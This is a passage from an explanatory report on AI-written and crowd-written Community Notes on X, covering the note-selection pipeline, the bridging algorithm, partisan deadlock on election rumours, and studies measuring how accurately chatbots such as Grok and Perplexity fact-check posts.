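Only the Screenshot Rejector is specifically meant to compare a note's evidence with the post, and it applies only to posts with pictures or video. If drafts from both models pass, the system submits the one by CN Grok. In a random tenth of cases, it could also submit the Grok 4.20 draft.

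If a submitted note has not become Helpful after one hour, and again after three, the models can write a new version. A Revision Rejector blocks the new version unless it differs meaningfully, for instance by adding a better source or removing an error.

Meanwhile, a Deletion Model checks the incoming ratings every 60 seconds. It groups them by the raters' usual viewpoints and estimates whether the note can still succeed. It can withdraw a note after five ratings, or after three if success looks unlikely enough. Early withdrawal saves volunteers' time and protects the quota. A deleted note still counts toward the total number of notes in the hit rate, but a note that becomes Not Helpful is also subtracted from the Helpful total.

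### How 683,000 posts became 946 Helpful notes

The table shows how many posts reached each stage of the Community Writer during the four weeks of June. A post counts once in the drafting column even if the models wrote six drafts for it.

| Source of posts | Posts | Kept by the Notable Post Model | With a draft | With a submitted note | With a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed | 11,995 | 11,995 | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
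| Large feed | 64,627 | 55,840 | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL feed | 181,702 | 98,858 | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL feed | 682,889 | 116,649 | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |
| Second attempts | 182,143 | 14,253 | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 |
| Revisions | 37,388 | 36,632 | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 |
| Total | – | – | 239,850 | 40,050 | 3,637 |

The Notable Post Model removed 566,240 posts, or 83%, from the XXL feed without any research into whether they were true. Miller and colleagues measured how this affected posts on which human volunteers had written a Helpful note. The feed contained 73.4% of those posts before the cut and 55.8% after it, so the model removed about a quarter of the ones that had been in the feed.

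The two writing models then produced no draft for about a third of the remaining posts. The published figures don't separate posts that needed no correction from those that lacked good enough sources. The MIT writer skipped posts four times as often because they needed no correction as because they lacked good enough sources, but it worked from different posts and instructions.

The filters stopped the drafts for 67,806 posts, or 88% of the posts that had one. Some were presumably wrong or badly sourced, and others may have been accurate but seemed unlikely to win raters' approval. The filters are stricter for posts from the larger feeds, where fewer people have asked for a note.

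Finally, 8,035 of the 8,981 posts with a submitted note did not get one labelled Helpful. Raters did not necessarily reject the notes on those posts. About 88% of all notes on X, by people and AI combined, are labelled Needs More Ratings (DiResta, 2026, in *Briefing*), and the Deletion Model withdraws others early.

Across all sources, the Community Writer produced drafts for about 240,000 posts and earned about 3,600 Helpful notes, a yield of 1.5%. The larger number includes some posts more than once because a post can move from one feed to another. A correct draft can fail at any stage because too few people are interested or because raters disagree, so the low yield isn't an error rate. Most of the unsuccessful drafts used X's computing power but not volunteers' time, since raters saw notes from about 40,000 entries in the table, a sixth of those with drafts.

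Few outsiders could afford so many failed drafts. The MIT writer's budget for using the models limited it to 1,614 published notes in three months. Of these, 211 (13%) became Helpful, compared with 9% for the Community Writer. But the two worked at different times and from different posts, and the Community Writer covered large feeds where notes become Helpful less often.

X has released the Community Writer's code, so another platform could copy the design. But it would have to train the selection models on its own users' requests and ratings, and its losses at each step could be quite different.

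### Collaborative notes and chatbot checks

X added another way to write notes with AI on 5 February 2026. When a contributor with a good record requests a note, Grok drafts one, and other contributors rate it and suggest improvements. Grok then writes a new version if it judges the change to be a real improvement. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) reported that X hoped the feedback would also improve its models. Contributors can influence the text of these *collaborative notes* while it can still change, whereas the Community Writer mostly learns from their ratings.

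In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied all 19,146 versions of notes that the system had produced on 10,600 posts by 5 May. About 40% of the suggestions challenged a factual claim, 21% concerned whether the post needed a note, and 5% objected to the use of AI. Grok adopted 38% of the criticisms of sources but only 1% of the suggestions that expressed a value judgement. Raters found the later versions more helpful on average, and notes with more revisions improved more.

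Even with this improvement, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the Helpful status needed for publication, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human ones over the same period. The main obstacle seems to be a shortage of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, half the number a note effectively needs. X treats each version as a new note, so the rating count restarts with every revision, and only 41% of those who rated a first version also rated the second.

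The posts may also have been harder to check. De and colleagues found that 76.5% of them had no other proposed note, which could mean that other writers had looked for evidence and found none, or that nobody else had looked. Either way, collaborative notes reached posts that the other methods mostly missed.

A chatbot check skips selection and approval. The user has already chosen the post, so the chatbot doesn't have to predict whether it will attract enough interest. The chatbot also normally answers anyone who asks, even when the evidence is too thin for an AI note writer to submit a note. No Deletion Model withdraws the answer if the first readers object.

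Unlike Grok, the Community Writer doesn't give "true" verdicts. If a post is accurate, it doesn't draft a note. A reader who sees no note can't tell whether the system found the post accurate, rejected its own draft, or never checked the post.

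## How does the crowd decide which notes are shown?

Once a person or an AI writer has submitted a note, volunteers rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first Twitter recommended a note if at least 84% of these ratings were favourable, so any group that voted in large numbers could sway the result. A note's raters are also rarely a balanced panel, because most come across it while scrolling. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) report in *Birdwatch* that people who follow an author are much more likely than others to rate notes on that author's posts. They describe the bridging algorithm that Twitter, their employer, adopted in place of the vote count. It takes into account who approved a note as well as how many did.

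### The formula

The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = general average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater factor × note factor)

- The *general average* reflects how readily raters as a whole approve notes.
- *Leniency* is how much more readily this particular rater approves notes than others do.
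- The *rater factor* stands for the rater's viewpoint. Nobody tells the algorithm anyone's politics. It gives similar numbers to people who have rated the same notes in the same way.
- The *note factor* shows which viewpoint a note appeals to. If the rater factor and the note factor are both positive or both negative, their product raises the predicted rating. If one is positive and the other negative, it lowers the prediction.
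- The note's *helpfulness* is the approval that the other parts don't explain. This score alone decides the note's status.

The algorithm looks for the set of numbers that makes the following total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared averages, leniencies and helpfulness scores) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The last two terms are penalties, which pull every number towards zero unless the ratings justify a larger one. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on the factors, so the algorithm attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where it can and counts only the rest towards the note's helpfulness score. In the 2022 version, a note needed a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 to become Helpful. A score of −0.08 or less made it Not Helpful, and anything in between left it at Needs More Ratings.

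Each rater has only one factor. Twitter tried adding a second, but the prediction error fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. In 2025, Li and colleagues, some of whom work for X, still described the same formula as the core of the system, although X has added further checks around it.

### Two notes with the same approval

Suppose ten people rate two notes on the Eastmere post. Note A gives the election office's list of open polling places. Note B calls the picture a right-wing trick to keep people at home. Based on their earlier ratings, the algorithm has placed eight raters on the left, with a factor of −1, and two on the right, with a factor of +1. All ten are equally lenient, and the general average is 0.3. A different group of eight approves each note.

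| | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Overall approval | Note factor | Helpfulness score | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 0.12 | 0.56 | Helpful |
| Note B | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | −0.50 | 0.20 | Needs More Ratings |

With factors of −1 and +1, a note's helpfulness score before penalties is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus the general average, which is 0.3 here. Note A's approval rates of 75% and 100% average 0.875, so it scores 0.575. Note B's rates of 100% and 0% average 0.5, so it scores 0.2. The penalties, applied once to each note, lower note A's score to 0.56 and barely change note B's, so note A still scores higher, although a vote count would have tied them.

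The two people on the right have as much say between them as the eight on the left, so each of their ratings counts four times as much. If one of them had rejected note A, its score would have dropped to 0.32 and X would not have displayed it. The formula mainly corrects for uneven turnout, so if five people from each side had rated the notes, the score would have depended only on overall approval.

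Now suppose an equally good note C has four ratings, all approvals from people on the left. Its score is only 0.12, because the approvals could reflect either the note's accuracy or its politics, and the algorithm's penalties favour the political explanation. A hundred more approvals from the left would still leave it at 0.12. Note C also has too few ratings to be scored by the 2022 version, which required five, and today's effective minimum is ten.

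### Whose ratings count

Twitter ran the calculation twice. The first run left out people with fewer than ten ratings and gave each remaining note a provisional status. Twitter then compared people's early ratings with those statuses and kept only raters who had agreed with at least 66% of them. Raters who had also written notes needed at least five times as many Helpful notes as Not Helpful ones, and a minimum average score. These rules removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings before the final run. They presumably removed careless raters, but they would also have removed people who often disagreed with the consensus for good reasons.

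Wojcik and colleagues compared the formula with the old 84% rule and other methods in a survey of 7,387 Twitter users in December 2021. Democrats rated the notes it selected about three percentage points more helpful than those selected by the baseline methods, and Republicans about ten points. Twitter had used that survey to choose between algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the winner's advantage. In a second survey, of 15,935 users in April 2022, nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. The formula seems to have made notes more acceptable to Republicans, but a large gap between the parties remained.

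### Where the ratings go

Most notes never get a verdict of helpful or unhelpful. DiResta reports that 88% are labelled Needs More Ratings. R Street similarly found that, of 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, 79% had that label and another 7% had not yet entered scoring.

Ratings are plentiful overall but unevenly spread. Volunteers mostly rate what they happen to see, so ratings pile up on notes attached to popular posts. The notes in R Street's data attracted 33.6 million ratings, an average of 79 per note, or about eight times the effective minimum. But Miller and colleagues found that 54% of the notes at Needs More Ratings in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings.

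For each kind of writer, R Street divided the total number of ratings on all notes by the number of notes that became Helpful. The last row of the table uses R Street's assumption that a rating takes a minute and a half.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings received | 1,724,015 | 31,895,441 |
| Average ratings per note | 54.8 | 81.3 |
| Helpful rate | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Ratings per Helpful note | 304 | 908 |
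| Volunteers' time per Helpful note | 7.6 hours | 22.7 hours |

The threefold difference has two causes. AI notes were twice as likely to become Helpful, and each one attracted about a third fewer ratings. The lower number of ratings may reflect where and when AI writers posted more than how well they wrote, since notes on less popular posts get fewer ratings anyway. Rejected notes explain very little of the difference, although R Street also credits AI writers with wasting fewer ratings on them. Notes labelled Not Helpful received only about 2% of the ratings on AI notes and 3% of those on human notes. Nearly all the rest went to undecided notes and to Helpful notes, many of which received more ratings than they needed.

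The Community Writer needs even fewer ratings for each Helpful note. In June 2026 its notes received 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of Helpful notes, so notes from all other writers combined took nearly four times as many ratings per Helpful note. Of the ratings on the Community Writer's notes, 29% went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by X's top human writers. Its early withdrawals and its choice of posts explain part of the difference.

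More drafts alone would therefore achieve little, but a writer that uses ratings well can still increase the number of published notes. Daily Helpful notes rose 86% over the first year of AI writers, which would have been difficult if ratings capped the number of published notes at a fixed level.

Of the 22,499 AI notes with the status "Needs More Ratings", R Street found that only 7,040 were short of ratings. The other 15,459, or 69%, were held back by a filter for notes whose early support comes mostly from one side. Some of these had dozens of ratings, most of them favourable. R Street says in one passage that more ratings could not get such notes shown, and in another that ratings from the other side still could. The formula supports the second view. Note C, for example, needs a few approvals from the right, however many it gets from the left.

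### When one side will not agree

In the days after the Los Angeles mayoral primary of 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that a batch of 24,000 votes contained none for Spencer Pratt, the main conservative candidate. The rumour began with a screenshot taken between two updates to the Associated Press's automated feed. The first update covered one group of candidates, and the second, a minute later, covered the group that included Pratt. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either main rival. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact (2026) rated the claim false, and the US attorney in Los Angeles, a Trump appointee, reached the same conclusion from the county's records.

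DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts making the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the rumour, with links to sources such as the county's results page, but none of the 60 had become Helpful by 10 June. NoteTracker, a public tool from Toronto Metropolitan University that distinguishes notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones, classed nearly all 60 as deadlocked.

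DiResta argues that when one political side wants to believe a claim, party-line disagreement can veto a basic fact-check. With the numbers from Eastmere, the formula requires a note that everyone on the left approves to also get approval from about two-fifths of the raters on the right. A few partisans can't block the note if others on their side approve it, but a solid majority of one side can.

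DiResta wrote about this one rumour because the system had failed, but political notes do sometimes succeed. In R Street's data, 5.7% of human notes on politics reached Helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes on all subjects. For AI notes, the rates were 15.8% on politics and 18.0% on all subjects. The political figures include corrections that threaten nobody's beliefs, so they probably understate how hard it is to correct a claim like the one about Pratt.

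Before the November midterms, DiResta also used her own AI writer to submit a note against a false rumour that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was in a mental hospital. IBTimes UK's *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (2026) reported on an analysis that found 605 copied or near-identical posts spreading the rumour, but no independent proof that anyone had coordinated them. Notes on these posts would face both the rating shortage and the partisan split. If every copy needed its own note, ten ratings per note would total 6,050, while the average number of ratings used per Helpful AI note would bring the total to about 184,000. Some people inclined to believe the rumour would also have to approve the notes.

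Other platforms may have the same problem, but outsiders can't count deadlocked notes on Meta's apps as they can on X. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed Meta's notes from the first nationwide American vote since the company dropped its US fact-checkers. Notes appeared on politicians' posts, so the need for agreement did not keep them off political subjects altogether. But some of them were not fact-checks, and people presumably agree more easily on a note that adds uncontroversial background than on one that calls a politician's claim false.

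### What the strictness buys

Twitter deliberately made the test hard to pass. Wojcik and colleagues explain that they preferred missing some good notes to showing bad ones, because bad notes could harm the programme's reputation. They had reason to worry about trust, as they cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. Li and colleagues argue that people trust notes because of who judges them, regardless of who drafts them. If so, a conservative reader who sees a note correcting a conservative politician can infer that other conservatives approved it, but could not infer this from a newspaper's verdict.

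The Los Angeles case also gives this defence some support. Eight of the 60 notes argued that the false claim was true, and one of the incorrect notes cited only Grok as evidence. The test that kept 51 accurate notes from being shown also blocked these eight. Some of them might have been shown if the rumour's audience had decided by a simple vote.

Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem either, because the formula uses only the ratings, not the evidence. If the same ten people rated an accurate note about the vote count, and the left approved it while the right rejected it, it would score 0.20. Note B, the jibe about a right-wing trick, has the same score, so any threshold low enough to show the accurate note would also show note B.

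But notes only help readers if they appear, and the system often shows none on the claims that divide people most. DiResta supports crowd notes as a complement to professional fact-checks but objects to relying on notes alone. The fact-checkers behind the old labels at least compared a claim about a ballot count with the actual count, even if many readers dismissed them. Agreement between opponents is good evidence that a note is fair, but a lack of agreement doesn't mean the facts are in doubt, though a reader who sees no note may think so.

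### Would the proposed remedies help?

Several proposals try to get more published notes from the same volunteers. Miller and colleagues describe *Supernotes*, a method that combines the proposed notes on a post into a single better one. Its developers tested it on recruited participants, outside X's live system. Merging should help where competing notes divide the available ratings. If three notes receive six ratings each, the total of 18 would be enough for one note to succeed, but six is too few for any of them. The merged note would still have to collect its own ratings, a difficulty that X's collaborative notes also face. Merging would probably have done little in Los Angeles, where 51 accurate notes, 13 of them by AI writers, had already failed despite using different wordings and sources.

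R Street suggests sending raters first to notes by writers whose earlier notes did well. It estimates that if all 7,040 AI notes that lacked enough ratings got them, 6,193 would become Helpful, more than doubling the number of Helpful AI notes. The estimate assumes that these notes would succeed as often as AI notes that had already received a verdict, 88.8% of which were Helpful. That percentage excludes notes that got enough ratings but deadlocked. When those are included, the share of Helpful notes falls to 26%. At that rate, the extra ratings would produce about 1,800 more Helpful notes, still an increase of nearly a third.

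X already gives top writers' notes priority when it notifies people of notes to rate. It might gain more by also choosing whom to notify. A note with eight approvals from the left needs raters from the right, and ten more raters from the left would add almost nothing. X has the rater factors it would need to make this choice. Targeted notifications could settle cases where one side never saw the note, but they would only confirm the deadlock where that side has seen the evidence and rejects it.

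Another option is to learn more from each rating. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that the current model, after accounting for viewpoint, gives all raters equal influence regardless of their judgement. They propose a version that aims to need fewer ratings and resist manipulation better. Li and colleagues suggest reusing an approved note on posts that repeat the same claim. This could save thousands of ratings on the 605 posts about Talarico, provided that one note is approved first. Li and colleagues warn that attaching notes people consider unnecessary could damage trust, and suggest letting users vote against the match separately from the note.

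AI raters would end the shortage, since a model can rate as many notes as X can pay for. If predictions like the Community Writer's replaced votes, a model that accurately imitated conservative raters would reject the Los Angeles notes just as they did. A model that approved the notes because the county's records supported them would be acting as a fact-checker, and people would need reasons to trust it as one. It could also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the note. Li and colleagues would rather have AI help people rate. One model would criticize a note's sources and reasoning, another would defend them, and a volunteer would decide between the two. This might make ratings more careful, but it is less clear that it would make them quicker, because the volunteer would have more to read.

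Of these remedies, only a fast lane for professionals deals directly with partisan deadlock, because a fact-checking organisation's verdict would appear without waiting for the crowd. For the Los Angeles rumour, the evidence was public and professional fact-checkers agreed on it. But PolitiFact was still gathering evidence on 8 June, four days after the earliest post it examined, so its verdict would have come late. Crowd notes were invented partly because such verdicts were slow. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, an interview with the programme's designers, Keith Coleman recalled that decisions by companies and fact-checkers often took several days, "the equivalent of infinity in internet time".

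A fast lane would also bring back fact-checkers, whom many conservatives distrust. If X displayed their verdicts as ordinary Helpful notes, readers could no longer assume that people from both sides had approved every Helpful note. A separate label with the fact-checker's name would avoid that confusion. It would persuade fewer sceptics than a note with cross-party approval, but no such note appeared in Los Angeles.

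## How often are AI fact-checks right?

To judge whether an AI fact-check is right, researchers need another verdict to compare it with. Some use professional fact-checkers' verdicts, some use the notes that X displays, and others ask experts to review the AI's full answers. A chatbot can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### What the scores measure

Professional fact-checkers sometimes disagree with each other, so even a perfect chatbot would not always agree with them. Suppose two fact-checkers rate posts as true or false, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of posts and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. An equally accurate chatbot whose mistakes were also independent would agree with each of them 68% of the time, and one that never made a mistake would agree only 80% of the time. A chatbot's rate of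 agreement with fact-checkers therefore means little unless we know how often the fact-checkers agree with each other.

Scores also depend on how many verdicts are possible. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when researchers reduced them to true or false. On PolitiFact's full six-point scale, it matched between 10% and 47%, depending on the label.

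Agreement with displayed notes mainly shows whether a chatbot catches misleading posts, because X never displays a note confirming that a post is accurate. In Wack and Warren's data, X displayed a note on 1.6% of the posts that Grok rated true and 7.0% of those it rated false. Those percentages come to about 800 posts, of which Grok rated roughly a fifth true. Some of these verdicts may have been right, because 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts that Grok rated true dealt with framing, context or side details and didn't dispute the main claim. Grok can't have copied most of its answers from the notes, because only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one before a user first asked Grok about the post.

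Experts who review whole answers find more faults. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of more than 3,000 answers, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). Problems with sources were more common (31% of answers) than factual inaccuracies (20%). An answer with the right verdict but the wrong link could therefore count as faulty in this review, though it would be marked correct if only verdicts were compared.

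Average accuracy can also overstate how well a model checks the claims that matter most. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models verify individual claims from AI answers about misleading information on Japanese social media. All six did worse on claims that directly answered the user's question than on claims that added background.

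### Grok and Perplexity against professionals

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They compared the chatbots' answers on 100 of the posts with ratings by human fact-checkers. Wack and Warren's lower count of requests comes from a later version of the study.

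| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grok with fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity with fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |
| Grok with Perplexity, on all posts that both rated | 52.6% |

Grok and Perplexity each agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The two chatbots gave opposite ratings, one true and the other false, to 13.6% of the posts they both rated. Their ratings differed less sharply on about another third.

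The later version, from September 2026, uses 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. The gap shrank partly because Grok scored higher and partly because the fact-checkers agreed less often on this sample. Similar agreement rates don't mean that Grok makes the same kinds of mistakes as fact-checkers. They may differ mainly on borderline posts, while a chatbot may also misjudge clear ones.

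In the earlier version, Renault and colleagues also tested versions of Grok through its programming interface (API), which lets software send questions directly to a model. These agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok account on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Several differences could explain this. Researchers using an API can choose the model, write careful instructions and ask the same neutral question every time. The account on X responds to whatever users write in a thread, including jokes, and posts a short reply after a median of 59 seconds. The API test may also have come later, when the web held more evidence about the posts. A good API score therefore doesn't show that users on X get equally good answers.

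Wack and Warren found higher agreement between the two chatbots when they gave Perplexity's search model a sample of posts that Grok had rated in early 2026. Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's true verdicts and 79.8% of its false ones. These percentages exclude posts that Grok rated mixed or that Perplexity could not decide on, so they cover the easier cases. Of 167 claims that Grok had called mixed, Perplexity rated 100 accurate. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement with a person who has investigated the claim, because both chatbots may have found the same unreliable page.

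### Claims that PolitiFact had already checked

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on thousands of claims from PolitiFact's archive. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, from True to Pants on Fire, or state that it had too little information. The researchers first calculated two numbers for each of the six labels. *Precision* is the share of the model's uses of the label that match PolitiFact's, and *recall* is the share of PolitiFact's uses of the label that the model matches. They then combined them:

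F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The *macro F1* score is the average of the F1 scores for the six labels. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that labels every claim False scores at most one sixth.

The standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when they relied only on what they had learned in training. Models that work through a problem in steps before answering scored just 0.06 higher on average. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and its smaller version's by 0.35, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and rarely gave any links. The paper calls the gains from search moderate, which doesn't describe either group of models well.

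| What GPT-4o could use | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Only its training | 0.27 |
| Web search | about 0.77 |
| Summaries of PolitiFact's articles | 0.90 |

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* emphasises the result in the last row. For each claim, the researchers' system retrieved summaries of the most similar articles from a database of 24,451 PolitiFact fact-checks. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right article was among the first three results 96% of the time, so GPT-4o mostly had to recognise the matching article and repeat its label. Web search gave it some of the same help, since 46% of its answers with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article.

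The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can reliably apply an existing fact-check. That would help with copied rumours, such as the 605 posts about James Talarico, once someone had checked the first post. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how well chatbots check new claims, and DeVerna and colleagues did not test breaking news.

They also found that the GPT models' sources were mostly credible but leaned left, even without PolitiFact. The lean could reflect the models, their search tools or the range of sources available.

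Later models don't necessarily gain as much from search. *WildSEEK*, a test from August 2026 that covered GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no meaningful improvement in the models' factual accuracy when they could search the web. But it used general questions, and the models may have been able to answer many of them from memory.

### Fakes and breaking news

In June 2025, during the first days of the war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, captioned as Tel Aviv, received more than 6.8 million views on X. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined 312 replies that Grok gave to users who asked about the video. Before a crowd note appeared, 31% of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage in Tel Aviv. Another 3% accepted the damage as real but named a different airport. Grok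 sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. It also reported seeing the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, where the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

X displayed a crowd-written note under the post at about 2.39 p.m., and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok used the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, although some later replies still treated the footage as real. The note took longer to appear than Grok's replies, but it improved many of them.

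In another case, Grok confirmed an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings as real, based on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate, but evidence of an attack doesn't show that a particular video comes from it. These cases don't give an overall error rate for Grok during the war. DFRLab also looked at more than 170 replies about a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel, and found that Grok consistently answered that it could not verify the claim.

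A year later, results were still mixed. During the 2026 Middle East conflict, Grok sometimes missed manipulated material and sometimes gave accurate answers that cited professional fact-checkers, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026).

Since February 2026, staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, have put a neutral question about each claim they check to ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini. They ask just before publishing their own article, when the chatbots have the least information to draw on, and again afterwards. In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 of them before publication. They do not give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate.

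Of the 33 errors before publication, 27 concerned pictures or video. Fourteen of these involved items that were AI-made, faked or edited, such as a picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight. The other 13 mostly involved real footage from a different place or time. Grok and ChatGPT, for example, said footage of a fire near Glasgow Central station was from Tel Aviv. Better detection of AI fakes would have addressed only about half of the visual errors. For the rest, a chatbot needs to find out where the footage first appeared.

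OpenAI and Google objected to how Full Fact ran the test, and X did not respond. OpenAI pointed out that the staff had used the API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT service, and had given the model links to posts instead of the image or video files. This objection is fair for visual claims, because a model may be unable to open the picture behind a link. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that the claims "were consistently debunked" when it tried them again on the Gemini website. But Google did this after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact-checks were already online, so its result doesn't show what answers users would have got from the website on the day a rumour appeared. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three versions, also contributed to seven of the 33 errors.

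In many cases, models corrected their answers after Full Fact published an article on the claim. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair window or a miscaptioned Green Party video did so. On other claims, some models repeated their mistakes. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then denied that he was the mayor of New York.

Elections have the same timing problem. Some official websites block bots, as DiResta found, and on election day officials may be too busy running the vote to explain a new rumour. In 2020, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA ran a Rumor Control website that quickly answered viral rumours. A similar page would give chatbots and AI note writers something to cite.

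### Known falsehoods, polluted sources and weaker languages

Chatbots do better on older falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked six popular chatbots 30 questions in mid-July. The questions covered 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true, such as a question about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

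NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if its opening, analysis and conclusion were all correct. On average, the chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to leave a falsehood unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, though Google's debunked most of the false stories while Microsoft Bing's mostly failed to.

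Some of the failures contained useful warnings. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Six paragraphs in, it said it could find no official confirmation. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have seen only the false story.

Unreliable sources seem to explain part of the problem. NPR found that Anthropic's Claude cited state-aligned sites more often in failed answers than in successful ones. NPR also cites research by Morgan Wack showing that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) compared four assistants on 100 claims and found that Perplexity used the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited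 unreliable ones more often on sensitive topics.

Good sources can be even scarcer in other languages. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten pro-China falsehoods. When asked ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 24% of their answers in English and 33% in Mandarin. For example, Mistral's chatbot was asked whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. It answered in English that there was no credible evidence, but in Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

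The subject of a question affected the error rate more than its language did. In English, the chatbots got 15% of questions about the West wrong and 33% of questions about Taiwan, where few international outlets report local news. In Mandarin, the rates were 25% and 38%. The scores for individual chatbots are less reliable, because each answered only 20 ordinary questions per language. Meta AI's error rate was 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin, a difference of three answers.

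NewsGuard's earlier audits tested chatbots on different falsehoods. *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?* (Desmarais, 2025) reported in September 2025 that the chatbots gave false information in about one answer in three. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at just over 28% in January 2026. The fall to 24% for English in July may partly reflect the choice of questions, since all the July claims were pro-China. The July audit also included Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, both well behind the newest models at the time. None of these audits covers the models released since the summer of 2026, which may do better.

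A chatbot can give a wrong answer from an accurate source if the source is out of date. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots the same questions about British public life every day for ten weeks, and scored the answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive subjects. But some answers presented an outdated policy or figure as current, or gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied to all of it.

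### How accurate are the notes people write?

Displayed notes by human writers did much better in an expert review published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024. Researchers at the University of California San Diego randomly sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines from the first year after the programme's worldwide launch in December 2022. The reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. ASCP's *Community Notes On X Debunk COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation, Study Finds* (2024) reports that they judged 97% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. Only 7% of the notes cited a low-credibility source.

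This 97% and Grok's 54.5% measure different things. The experts checked whether a note's statements were true, while Renault and colleagues checked whether a verdict matched a fact-checker's. Vaccines also have a large body of published research, and the notes mostly targeted "low-hanging fruit", in the words of PatientEngagementHIT's *Community Notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X*.

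Above all, the notes had been filtered in a way that chatbot checks are not. Their writers chose which posts to correct, and X displays only about a tenth of proposed notes. A chatbot would probably look more accurate too if it could withhold the least convincing nine out of every ten answers. AI notes on X go through the same vote, but the ratings in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* measure how helpful people found those notes. An expert review like the one in *JAMA* would be a better test of whether they are true.

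### How a small error rate adds up
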